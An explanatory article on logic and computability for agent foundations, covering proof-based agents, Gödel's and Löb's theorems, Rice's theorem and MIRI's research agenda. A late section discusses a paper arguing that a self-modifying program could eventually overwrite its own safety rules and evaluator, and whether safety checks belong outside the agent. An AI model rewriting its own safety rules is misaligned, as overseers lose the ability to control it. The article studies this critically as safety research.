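# Mathematical logic, provability and computability for agent foundations: the results, their uses and how much a newcomer needs

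## Why did research on idealized agents turn to mathematical logic?

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of idealized agents, which are programs that take in information, reason about the world and choose actions. These programs are defined on paper and are often far too slow to run. The field grew out of concern about AI systems that might one day surpass their designers, and much of its early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Researchers there borrowed heavily from mathematical logic, which studies formal languages and the proofs one can write in them, and from computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot compute. Most of the borrowed results are decades older than the field and were not developed with agents in mind.

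The link is a situation that ordinary game theory rarely considers, in which one program must choose how to act toward another program whose source code it can read. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give everyday analogues, such as a company that reads another company's bylaws. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to working mathematicians, begins its tour of the field with the same situation. The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program in that game has reason to predict whether its opponent will cooperate. A program that writes its own replacement faces a similar question about the replacement, and so does one that considers copying another program's strategy.

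In each case the question is what a program will do. If the program makes no random choices, its code and input determine the answer, just as the definition of π determines its millionth digit. If we know both and still can't say what the program will do, what we lack is a mathematical fact that we haven't worked out yet.

An agent can't always predict what another program will do by running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) notes that if both players try this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither reaches an answer. An agent that builds a successor faces a different difficulty. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that a program that could check in advance what its successor would do in every scenario would already know all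 the successor's choices, so the successor would be no smarter than its parent.

The remaining option is to establish facts about all of a program's runs by argument, without going through them, and logic is the theory of such arguments. Suppose a program sets a counter to 0 and then adds 2 forever. Watching the counter can never show that it will not reach 7, but a short argument can. 0 is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so the counter is always even.

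### Theories, proofs and code numbers

A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the most important requirement here, that a mechanical procedure can tell whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules.

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard example and the default theory in this field. Its language has a symbol for zero, a successor mark (so that 0′ is one and 0″ is two), addition, multiplication and the usual logical vocabulary. Its axioms are a few basic facts about these operations, together with induction. By induction, if 0 has some property, and x′ has it whenever x does, then every number has it. The argument about the counter was an induction. There are infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property that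 the language can express, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is routine.

Here is a proof in PA that one plus one is two. It uses the axioms x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′.

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, by the second axiom
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, by the first axiom
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0″, by putting line 2 into line 1

A proof is therefore a finite string of symbols that a program can check mechanically, line by line. PA has a test for whether a string is a proof but none for whether a sentence is a theorem, and Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing the two. The agents that Critch and colleagues define search for proofs by brute force, running the checker on every string up to a set length in alphabetical order.

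A theory of whole numbers can describe programs because of a coding that Kurt Gödel introduced. The coding gives each symbol a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The formula 0 = 0 then becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so coding the formulas' numbers in the same way turns a whole proof into one enormous number.

The same trick works for source code in any programming language, and for the complete record of a program's run, which is a finite sequence of memory states. "This program outputs C on that input" then becomes the claim that there is a number with certain arithmetical properties, namely one that codes such a run. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing an elaborate machine, with one chute where a ball enters and two where it may leave. One can write a sentence of PA that is true if and only if the ball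 leaves by the top chute.

### Provable, true, and provable according to PA

Once proofs are coded as numbers, "φ has a proof in PA" is itself a statement about numbers, and PA can express it. This leaves three similar claims to distinguish. The first, ⊢ φ, is a statement made outside PA that φ has a proof in PA. The second, □φ, is a sentence of arithmetic that expresses the same thing inside PA, using code numbers. Levine stresses that this sentence can appear as a line in PA's own proofs. The third is that φ is true, which means that it holds of the natural numbers, whether or not it has a proof.

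All three hold for "one plus one is two". They do not all hold for Goodstein's theorem, which states that every sequence of numbers formed by a certain rule eventually reaches 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 with methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it. So if φ is Goodstein's theorem, φ is true, but PA ⊢ φ does not hold and the sentence □φ is false.

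An asymmetry between ⊢ and □ also comes up in nearly every argument about proof-based agents. If φ has a proof, PA can verify it and so prove □φ. If φ has no proof, □φ is false, but PA may be unable to prove that, since it would have to show that none of the infinitely many numbers codes a proof of φ.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In PA's language, the sentence "not □(0 = 1)" expresses PA's consistency. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition. No single sentence in PA's language expresses PA's soundness, because that language cannot define truth. The closest substitute is an infinite list of sentences of the form "if □φ, then φ", one for each sentence φ.

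A consistent theory can be unsound. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding this false axiom produces no contradiction. The new theory proves that an opponent that searches for a contradiction in PA, and cooperates as soon as it finds one, will cooperate. But the opponent will search forever, so an agent that acted on the proof would cooperate with a program that never cooperates back. This is why Barasz and colleagues assume that PA is sound when they claim that nobody can exploit their proof-based agents.

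They also give an example in which consistency alone causes trouble. DefectBot is the program that defects whatever its input. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, but it cannot prove that no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. So an agent confined to PA can be certain what DefectBot does and still be unable to rule out a proof of the opposite. Adding "PA is consistent" as an axiom removes the difficulty.

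### What no program can work out

A function is computable if some program gives the right output for every input after finitely many steps. Doubling a number is computable, and so is checking whether a given string is a PA proof of a given sentence. In the 1930s Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact definition of computability. The definitions are equivalent, and most logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, that they capture the informal idea of a mechanical method.

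The best-known uncomputable function takes a program and an input and returns whether the program ever stops on that input. Computing it is called the halting problem. To prove that no program can do this, suppose that some program H could. We could then write a program q that takes the code of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own code. If H returns yes, q loops forever; if H returns no, q stops. When q runs on its own code, it therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

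Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that neither the problem nor the familiar proof appears there, and that Turing meant his machines to run forever. He showed instead that no program can decide whether another will keep printing digits forever. The familiar proof is in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since his paper supplied nearly all of the tools for the proof.

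The same construction works against a program P meant to predict whether any given agent will cooperate or defect. We can write an agent that runs P on the agent's own code and then does the opposite of what P predicts (a standard technique lets a program refer to its own code). For this agent, P gives either a wrong answer or none. The argument rules out a method that works for every agent, but P could still be right about a great many other agents, including most that anyone would want to write.

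However, anyone can list the programs that stop by running all programs side by side and noting each one as it finishes. This method doesn't list the programs that never stop. Similarly, a proof search ends if it finds a proof, but if no proof exists and the search has no length limit, it runs forever.

### MIRI's division of the problem

Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda turned these materials into a research programme, and MIRI followed it with companion papers into 2015. The agenda's largest part covers how to design an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all, and is divided into four topics.

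Work on realistic world-models starts from Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and favours the simple ones. Computability theory supplies both the hypotheses and the measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. But Solomonoff's predictor is outside the environment and receives data from it bit by bit. The agenda's question is what the corresponding problem is for an agent that is part of the environment and computed by it.

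Decision theory involves asking what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, but it is unclear what that means for a deterministic agent, which takes exactly one action. If such an agent faces an exact copy of itself and varies its own move while holding the copy's move fixed, it is considering a mathematical impossibility. Soares and Fallenstein saw a promising lead in the agents of Barasz and colleagues, which choose by proving things about each other, so the relevant logic is provability logic.

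Someone may know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know where the ball will come out. This is called *logical uncertainty*. Standard probability theory can't represent it, because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of what it knows. Since PA can express the claim about the ball, the agenda narrows the problem to assigning probabilities to sentences, which logicians had already studied. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive assignment in 2013, but in the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program could even approximate it.

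The agenda calls the problem of *trust in successors* Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Engineers sometimes use formal proof when they want very high confidence in software, such as an autopilot, and an agent about to build a smarter agent might want similar confidence. It would be convenient if the agent could argue that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons the same way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. Gödel's and Löb's theorems block this argument, at least for agents that work inside a theory like PA.

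The agenda's other two topics are how to design systems that tolerate programmers' mistakes and how to specify good goals. They mostly involve utility functions and learning from examples, and require little of the logic above.

### The case for logic when real systems do not prove theorems

MIRI agreed with the obvious objection that no plausible AI system chooses its actions by searching for proofs in PA. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked twelve reviewers to assess several MIRI papers. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that advanced systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". He defended using logic on the grounds that any capable system will have to reason about computations too long for it to carry out, including its own, and that logic is already a well-developed tool for stating and manipulating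 claims such as "this program outputs 7". Assigning probabilities to logical sentences seemed to him the simplest setting for building toy models of such reasoning and finding out where they fail.

The agenda had made a related point with chess. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build that tree, but practical chess programs can be understood as approximations of that search. Before such concepts existed, even a careful thinker could go badly wrong, as Edgar Allan Poe did in 1836 when he argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

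Some reviewers were unconvinced. One of the grant-maker's technical advisers thought the obstacles to self-trust found in logic were unlikely to be serious for practical AI, and another expected real agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic only when it helps. Soares answered that a heuristic that approximates something unworkable will probably not work well either. He added that diagonal arguments, like the one that rules out the halting-tester H, apply beyond logic.

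Soares is right about the diagonal argument, which nowhere mentions axioms or proofs. But it shows only that perfect prediction has limits, not that those limits matter for an agent with rough, revisable degrees of confidence. Soares conceded much of this. He agreed with the first adviser that principled probabilistic reasoning would most likely not meet analogous problems, and gave as one reason that humans more or less manage to trust themselves. Two years earlier, the agenda had stressed that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. The two positions are compatible if the obstacles are treated as faults to design away, and logic as the place where they are easiest to see. On that reading, the formal models are useful only when something learned from them also applies to more realistic agents, and this has to be checked for each result.

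The table pairs the main tools with the questions about agents that they serve.

| Logical tool | Question about agents |
|---|---|
| Peano Arithmetic and the coding of programs as numbers | How can one state exactly what a program will do? |
| The provability sentence □φ | How can an agent reason about what another agent, or the agent itself, can prove? |
| Consistency and soundness | When is it safe to act on a proof? |
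| The halting problem | Can one program predict all others? |
| Löb's theorem and provability logic | When do programs that search for proofs cooperate, and when can they approve a successor? |
| Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction | What should an agent expect from an unknown environment? |
| Fixed-point theorems, which guarantee that some set of predictions is consistent with the behaviour it leads to | How can agents predict each other when each one's choice depends on the prediction? |
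| Probabilities on logical sentences | How confident should an agent be before it has a proof? |

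## What do Gödel's incompleteness theorems say, and what do they not say?

The agent that defeats every would-be predictor runs the predictor on the agent's own source code, so it needs a way to obtain that code. Its program can contain a description from which it rebuilds the whole program. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, because a finite text is longer than any proper part of it. Gödel's theorems rely on the same construction, with sentences in place of programs.

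### Self-reference by substitution

Consider this instruction:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows it writes out the entire instruction. The words outside the quotation marks are a command, and the same words inside are the data that the command works on. In Python, the trick looks like this:

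`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The first part stores a template, in which `%r` marks a gap. The last command fills the gap with the quoted template and prints the result, which is the whole line. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a preprint on AI systems that improve themselves, traces the same design to John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. His machine has a tape that holds a blueprint of everything except the tape. The machine duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, then follows one copy to build a new machine and attaches the other copy to that machine.

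Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem covers all such cases. Let f be any computable procedure that turns each program into another program. Then there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f turns p into a program that prints p, then e is a quine. If f turns p into an agent that runs the predictor on p and does the opposite of what it predicts, then e is an agent that the predictor gets wrong. A programmer may therefore always write "let s be my own source code" and use s in the rest of the program.

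The diagonal lemma does the same for sentences. For every property A that PA can express, there is a sentence D such that PA proves "D if and only if A holds of D's code number". The proof builds D by filling a template with itself, as in the quine.

1. If n is the code number of a formula with a gap x, let sub(n) be the code number of the sentence that results from filling the gap with n. A program can compute sub, so PA can express it and verify each of its values.
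2. Let B(x) be the formula "A holds of sub(x)", and let b be the code number of B(x).
3. Let D be B(b), which is the sentence "A holds of sub(b)".
4. By the definition of sub, sub(b) is the code number of B(b), which is D. So PA proves that D is equivalent to "A holds of D's code number".

People often describe D as a sentence that says of itself that it has property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this description is useful but suggests too much, since the lemma shows only that two different sentences are provably equivalent, not that they mean the same thing. The proofs below need only the equivalence.

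In 1969 the mathematician William Lawvere showed that a single theorem underlies this lemma, the halting problem and Georg Cantor's proof that every set has more subsets than members. The theorem concerns a table whose rows and columns have the same labels and in which every possible row occurs. If f is any operation on the entries, applying f to each diagonal entry in order gives a row that must already be in the table, say under the label p. The entry in row p and column p is therefore equal to f applied to that same entry, so f leaves it unchanged and it is a fixed point of f.

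The operation "not", which swaps true and false, has no fixed point. Flipping every entry on the diagonal of a table of trues and falses therefore gives a row that isn't in the table. This is Cantor's result if each row represents a subset. Milewski, who explains the theorem for programmers, traces Turing's and Gödel's results to the same fact about negation. If a halting-tester existed, a program could compute the flipped diagonal of the table that records which programs stop on which inputs. The flipped diagonal would then have to be a row of that table, which is impossible. For the diagonal lemma, the rows are formulas, the columns are code numbers and the entries are sentences. Applying A to each entry on the diagonal gives the formula B, which is one of the rows, so A has a fixed point, D.

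Lawvere said in a 2007 interview, which nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* reproduces, that his fixed point theorem "demystified" Gödel's theorem. It does explain the diagonal step, but it doesn't help show that arithmetic can express "has a proof", which Gödel's theorem also requires.

### The first theorem

Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. It applies to every theory F that meets three conditions:

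- A program can recognise F's axioms.
- F contains a modest amount of arithmetic, or can translate it into its own terms. Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about addition and multiplication and no induction, is enough.
- F is consistent.

The conclusion is that F is incomplete, meaning that some sentence in F's language is one that F neither proves nor refutes. (To refute a sentence is to prove its negation.)

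The theorem fails if we drop any of the conditions. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that the theory whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic is complete. It is also consistent, but no program can recognise its axioms, so nobody could check a proof in it. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete. Alfred Tarski later proved the same for the standard first-order versions of Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of the real numbers. An inconsistent theory is trivially complete because it proves every sentence.

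The proof of the theorem for PA applies the diagonal lemma to the property "has no proof in PA". This gives a sentence G, informally "I am not provable", such that PA proves G ↔ not □G.

Suppose that PA proves G. PA can verify any proof in PA, so it also proves □G. But from G and the equivalence it proves not □G, so PA is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.

Now suppose that PA refutes G. By the equivalence, PA then proves □G, the claim that some number codes a proof of G. If PA is consistent, no number does, and PA can prove this for each number individually. PA would then prove that a number with a certain property exists, while also proving of each particular number that it lacks the property. This is not a contradiction, because no single proof can combine infinitely many such proofs. Gödel therefore had to assume slightly more than consistency, namely that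 PA proves no false claim that a number with some checkable property exists. The assumption matters because a consistent theory can prove such a falsehood, as PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" does.

Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, roughly "for any proof of me, there is a proof of my negation with a smaller code number". If PA is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute this sentence.

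G is also true if PA is consistent, because G is equivalent to the claim that PA has no proof of G, and PA has none. Adding G to PA as a new axiom gives a stronger theory, but that theory still meets all three conditions and so has its own unprovable sentence. The same happens after any further additions, as long as a program can still recognise the axioms and the theory stays consistent.

The halting problem gives a shorter proof of incompleteness if we assume that PA is sound. If PA were also complete, we could find out whether any given program halts by listing all proofs until one settled the question. No algorithm can do this for every program, so a sound PA must be incomplete.

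### The second theorem

The second incompleteness theorem states that a theory cannot prove its own consistency if it meets the same conditions and includes a little more arithmetic than Robinson's. For PA, the consistency sentence is "not □(0 = 1)", or Con for short.

The first half of the proof above showed that if PA is consistent, then G has no proof. That argument is elementary enough to write out as a proof in PA, so PA proves "if Con, then not □G". Since "not □G" is equivalent to G, PA also proves "if Con, then G". If PA also proved Con, it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do.

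The argument can be written out in PA only if the formula □ has certain properties, which Löb's theorem also needs. Suppose we replaced "has a proof" with "has a proof, and no proof of the negation has a smaller code number". For a consistent theory, both descriptions pick out exactly the same sentences. Yet PA proves that 0 = 1 has no proof in the altered sense. So the second theorem depends on how we express provability, not only on which sentences are provable.

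Gödel announced the first theorem in a discussion at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. John von Neumann was in the audience, and by 20 November he had worked out the second theorem for himself and written to Gödel about it. Gödel had already found it and submitted it for publication.

### Misreadings

In the introduction to his 2005 book *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse*, Franzén thought it safe to say that no other mathematical theorem has interested as many non-mathematicians as Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The philosopher Zach's review of the book quotes a claim from the internet that the Bible must be either inconsistent or incomplete. Franzén points out that the Bible is not a formal system of arithmetic. Other misreadings are harder to spot, but one can usually find the error by asking which condition or quantifier has been left out.

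Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that for every suitable theory there is a sentence the theory can neither prove nor disprove. The claim that "some truths can never be proved by anyone" misreads this as saying that there is a sentence no theory can settle. No such sentence exists, because any sentence is provable in a theory that has it as an axiom. Sevilla Molina's *Gödel's first incompleteness theorem*, on the forum LessWrong, may lead newcomers to agent foundations into this mistake, because it describes sentences that we cannot prove or disprove "no matter what axioms we take as true".

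ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is enough for all ordinary mathematics, but if it is consistent, some truths of arithmetic have no proof in it. To prove those, mathematicians would need principles that they do not currently treat as unproblematic. Gödel's theorems leave open whether there are arithmetical questions that no human method could ever answer. Gödel acknowledged this, though he doubted that such questions exist.

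One can consistently add either Con(PA) or its negation to PA, but this does not mean that mathematics has split into many equally good systems. If PA is consistent, the negation is false, and the theory that contains it is unsound.

**Incompleteness does not contradict Gödel's completeness theorem.** Two years before the incompleteness paper, Gödel proved in his dissertation that first-order logic, the logic PA uses, is complete (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kurt Gödel*). This means that a sentence has a proof from given axioms whenever it is true in *every* structure that satisfies them. The results seem to conflict only if the completeness theorem is misread as saying that a sentence has a proof from PA's axioms whenever it is true in the natural numbers.

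The completeness theorem and the first incompleteness theorem are compatible. If PA is consistent, G has no proof, so by the completeness theorem G must be false in some structure that satisfies all of PA's axioms. Such a structure contains the ordinary numbers followed by infinitely large ones. One of these infinitely large "numbers" meets the formal description of a proof of G, but it doesn't correspond to any proof that one could write down.

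**A consistent system such as PA cannot prove its own consistency, but another system may be able to prove it.** Gerhard Gentzen proved PA's consistency in 1936, using a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers and that PA cannot justify. ZFC also proves that PA is consistent.

It is also unclear what one would gain from a theory's proof of its own consistency. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so such a proof could not reassure anyone who doubted the theory. The second theorem matters more when a reasoner has to rely on one theory and cannot step outside it, as when an agent must decide whether to trust its successors.

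**"Humans can see truths that no machine can prove."** The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that for any consistent machine capable of arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true, but "which we can see to be true". He concluded that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose made similar arguments in books published in 1989 and 1994.

The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that we can see only that *if* the machine's theory is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this conditional too, as the sketch of the second theorem showed for PA. To assert the Gödel sentence outright, we would need to know that the theory is consistent, and Lucas needs us to be able to tell this for every theory that might describe a mind. Even logicians cannot always tell. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness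 results would not apply to Church's own system, which Kleene and Rosser later showed was inconsistent.

Lucas and Penrose have answered their critics, but there is wide agreement that their argument fails. Gödel claimed only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine, or some problems in arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable, or both. In 1967 Paul Benacerraf concluded only that Gödel's results are consistent with a person being a Turing machine (an idealized computer) but being unable to find out which one.

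Some philosophical uses of the theorems are respectable, and Zach thinks Franzén sometimes treats these too briefly. Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking both argued that physics can never have a complete theory, since such a theory would include arithmetic. Franzén objected that the incompleteness might affect only the theory's arithmetic and not its description of the physical world. Zach accepts this but adds that the question becomes serious once someone specifies what counts as a physical statement and what it means for a physical theory to be complete.

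### Can anyone verify an AI system?

The remaining misreading is that Gödel's or Turing's results mean nobody can ever verify an AI system. Its best support is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has it.

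The proof shows that a decider for such a property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property (if it has the property, we use its negation instead), and let g be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, we build a new program that runs p on x, ignores the result and then does whatever g does. If p stops on x, the new program computes the same thing as g, so it has the property. If p never stops on x, the new program loops forever on every input, so it lacks the property. Deciding whether the new program has the property therefore decides whether p stops on x.

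The misreading leaves out the words "for every program". No single method works on all programs, but someone can still prove a fact about a particular one, such as the program that adds 2 forever and never reaches 7. Developers can also choose what to verify, by writing a program with a proof in mind and discarding designs for which they can't find one. Rice's theorem even allows a checker that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" and is never wrong, as long as it sometimes answers "don't know" or fails to answer.

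The theorem does not apply to some systems. A neural network that accepts inputs of limited length and always finishes in a fixed number of steps has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one could test them all. There are far too many to test in practice, but questions about how the network behaves on them are still decidable. The theorem becomes relevant again if the network runs in a loop with unlimited memory.

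If PA is consistent, a program that searches for a contradiction in PA never stops, but Gödel's theorems imply that PA cannot prove this. A stronger theory can prove it, and the theorems give no reason to think that the programs people want to verify are like this one.

Zhang and colleagues provide a recent test of the distinction. They describe a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the simulated run and outputs a modified version of itself, which then does the same. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. They then choose a measure of performance that depends only on what a program computes. At this step they apply Rice's theorem correctly: if some programs reach a given score and some do not, no procedure can decide for every possible successor whether it reaches that score.

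In their discussion of AI safety, they infer that since an agent cannot certify the consequences of its modifications in general, "safety cannot rest on the agent's self-evaluation". This doesn't follow, because the agent only has to judge the successor it is about to become, not every possible successor, and it can reject any it cannot certify.

The paper's appendices describe an agent of this kind, the Gödel machine proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber. It rewrites itself only after proving, from axioms given in advance, that making the change now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the evaluation always finishes. Rice's theorem implies that such an agent will miss some good changes, but not that it will accept bad ones. This is consistent with the appendix's formal result that every evaluator is "unsound or incomplete", because an evaluator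 that accepts only proved improvements can be incomplete without being unsound. Its guarantee still depends on the quality of the axioms and the utility function.

Zhang and colleagues give a separate argument for placing safety checks outside the agent, which is that a self-modifying program can rewrite any part of its code, including its safety rules and its evaluator. But their proof that such a program would eventually overwrite a safety rule assumes an evaluator that accepts everything and a modification procedure that goes through all possible programs in turn. An agent that requires proofs might never overwrite one, although it would then need proofs about successors that also rely on proofs, which Löb's theorem makes difficult.

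## What is Löb's theorem, and which explanation of it works for a non-logician?

Gödel's second theorem shows that PA, if consistent, cannot prove that none of its own proofs ends in 0 = 1. Löb's theorem generalizes this from 0 = 1 to any sentence φ. It states that if PA proves □φ → φ, which means "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ", then PA proves φ.

The converse is easy to prove. If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ, because logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever B is true. So PA proves □φ → φ for exactly those sentences φ that it proves.

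PA can prove □φ → φ only when it proves φ itself, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the trivial case. This is surprising because the conditional is true for every φ if PA is sound, and most people who use PA believe that it is.

Suppose φ is 1 + 2 = 5. PA refutes φ, so within PA the conditional "if PA proves φ, then φ" is equivalent to "φ has no proof". That amounts to saying PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Goodstein's theorem is a less obvious case. It is true, so "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then it holds" is true too, but PA cannot prove that conditional either. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* uses an open problem as its example, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone found a proof in PA that the conjecture is true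 if PA proves it, we could use that proof to prove the conjecture.

Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* points out that the conditional □φ → φ can fail in structures that contain the infinitely large "numbers" of the previous section. In such a structure, □φ may hold only because one of these "numbers" codes a supposed proof of φ. Löb's theorem and the completeness theorem together imply that every sentence PA doesn't prove is false in some structure where such a "number" codes a supposed proof of it.

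### Henkin's question

Gödel's sentence G is, informally, "I am not provable". In June 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* about the opposite case, a sentence H that PA proves equivalent to □H, informally "I am provable". Does PA prove H, or is H independent, meaning that PA neither proves nor refutes it?

Both answers look possible, because H is true if it has a proof and false if it doesn't, and neither case is contradictory. Halbach and Visser suggest in *The Henkin Sentence* that Henkin had probably noticed that PA cannot refute H. If PA refuted H, it would prove that H has no proof. PA would then prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves everything.

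Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. Henkin supplied simple examples. If the formula is "x is provable, or x is this very sentence", the sentence that applies it to itself is trivially provable. If the formula is "x is provable, and x is not this very sentence", the resulting sentence is trivially refutable. Yet both formulas are true of exactly the provable sentences, since the first adds only a sentence that is provable anyway and the second excludes only one that is not provable. Henkin objected in a review that "provable, or equal to this sentence" expresses a different proposition from "provable", even though both hold of the same sentences, and that his question about the ordinary formula was still open.

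Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, answered Henkin's question by showing that PA proves H when the ordinary formula is used. Löb's theorem gives a one-line proof. H is equivalent to □H in PA, so PA proves □H → H, and by the theorem it proves H. Löb's first draft covered only Henkin's sentence. The journal's referee suggested the general theorem, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he was the referee.

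### The proof

The proof uses three properties of □, known as the derivability conditions. Löb listed five, but Halbach and Visser note that these are enough:

- **Verification:** if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. When a proof exists, PA can check it.
- **Chaining:** ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). A proof of "if φ, then χ" followed by a proof of φ gives a proof of χ, and PA proves that this works.
- **Internal verification:** ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA proves that whenever φ has a proof, "φ has a proof" has one too.

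Verification applies only to theorems, so it does not imply φ → □φ for every sentence φ. If PA is consistent, φ → □φ is false when φ is G, because G is true but has no proof.

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Informally, ψ is "if I am provable, then φ". Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then each line below is a theorem of PA.

| Line | Theorem | Reason | In plain language |
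|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma | ψ amounts to "if I have a proof, then φ". |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Verification of line 1 | Half of line 1 is that ψ implies "if ψ has a proof, then φ". PA can prove that this half has a proof. |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Chaining, from line 2 | A proof of ψ would give a proof of "if ψ has a proof, then φ". |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Chaining, from line 3 | To turn this into a proof of φ, we would also need a proof that ψ has a proof. |
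| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | Internal verification | A proof of ψ would provide that as well. |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 | So a proof of ψ would give a proof of φ. |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption | If φ has a proof, then φ. |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | Lines 6 and 7 | So if ψ has a proof, then φ. |
| 9 | ψ | Lines 1 and 8 | Line 8 is what ψ amounts to, so ψ follows. |
| 10 | □ψ | Verification of line 9 | PA has just proved ψ, so it can prove that ψ has a proof. |
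| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 | If ψ has a proof, then φ, and ψ has one. |

The proof never assumes that ψ has a proof, though it can feel circular. Lines 3 to 8 are all conditionals that establish only what would follow if ψ had one. The first six lines hold for any φ. The proof uses the assumption about φ only at line 7, to pass from a proof of φ to φ itself.

This argument can itself be formalized in PA, so PA proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this formalized version to Löb also.

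### From Löb to Gödel and back

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. "Not A" is equivalent to "if A, then a contradiction", so the consistency sentence "not □(0 = 1)" is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If PA proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent PA does not prove it.

In a short 1933 paper that Halbach and Visser quote, Gödel remarked that no system containing arithmetic can prove □φ → φ for every φ, because the case where φ is a contradiction would give the system a proof of its own consistency. Löb showed that such a system cannot prove □φ → φ for any φ that it does not already prove.

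One can also derive Löb's theorem from the second theorem. Assume again that PA proves □φ → φ, and let T be PA with "not φ" as an extra axiom.

1. PA proves "if not φ, then not □φ", which is the assumption turned around. So T proves that φ has no proof in PA.
2. If T led to a contradiction, PA could prove φ by assuming "not φ" and deriving that contradiction. So if φ has no proof in PA, T is consistent. This reasoning is elementary, and T can carry it out.
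3. Therefore T proves its own consistency.
4. By the second theorem, applied to T, T is inconsistent.
5. So "not φ" does lead to a contradiction in PA, which means that PA proves φ.

This argument is not circular, because the previous section proved the second theorem from Gödel's sentence G without using Löb's theorem. For a reader who already accepts the second theorem, this argument is quicker and makes Löb's theorem look less like a trick. It doesn't show where the self-reference is, because that is in the proof of the second theorem.

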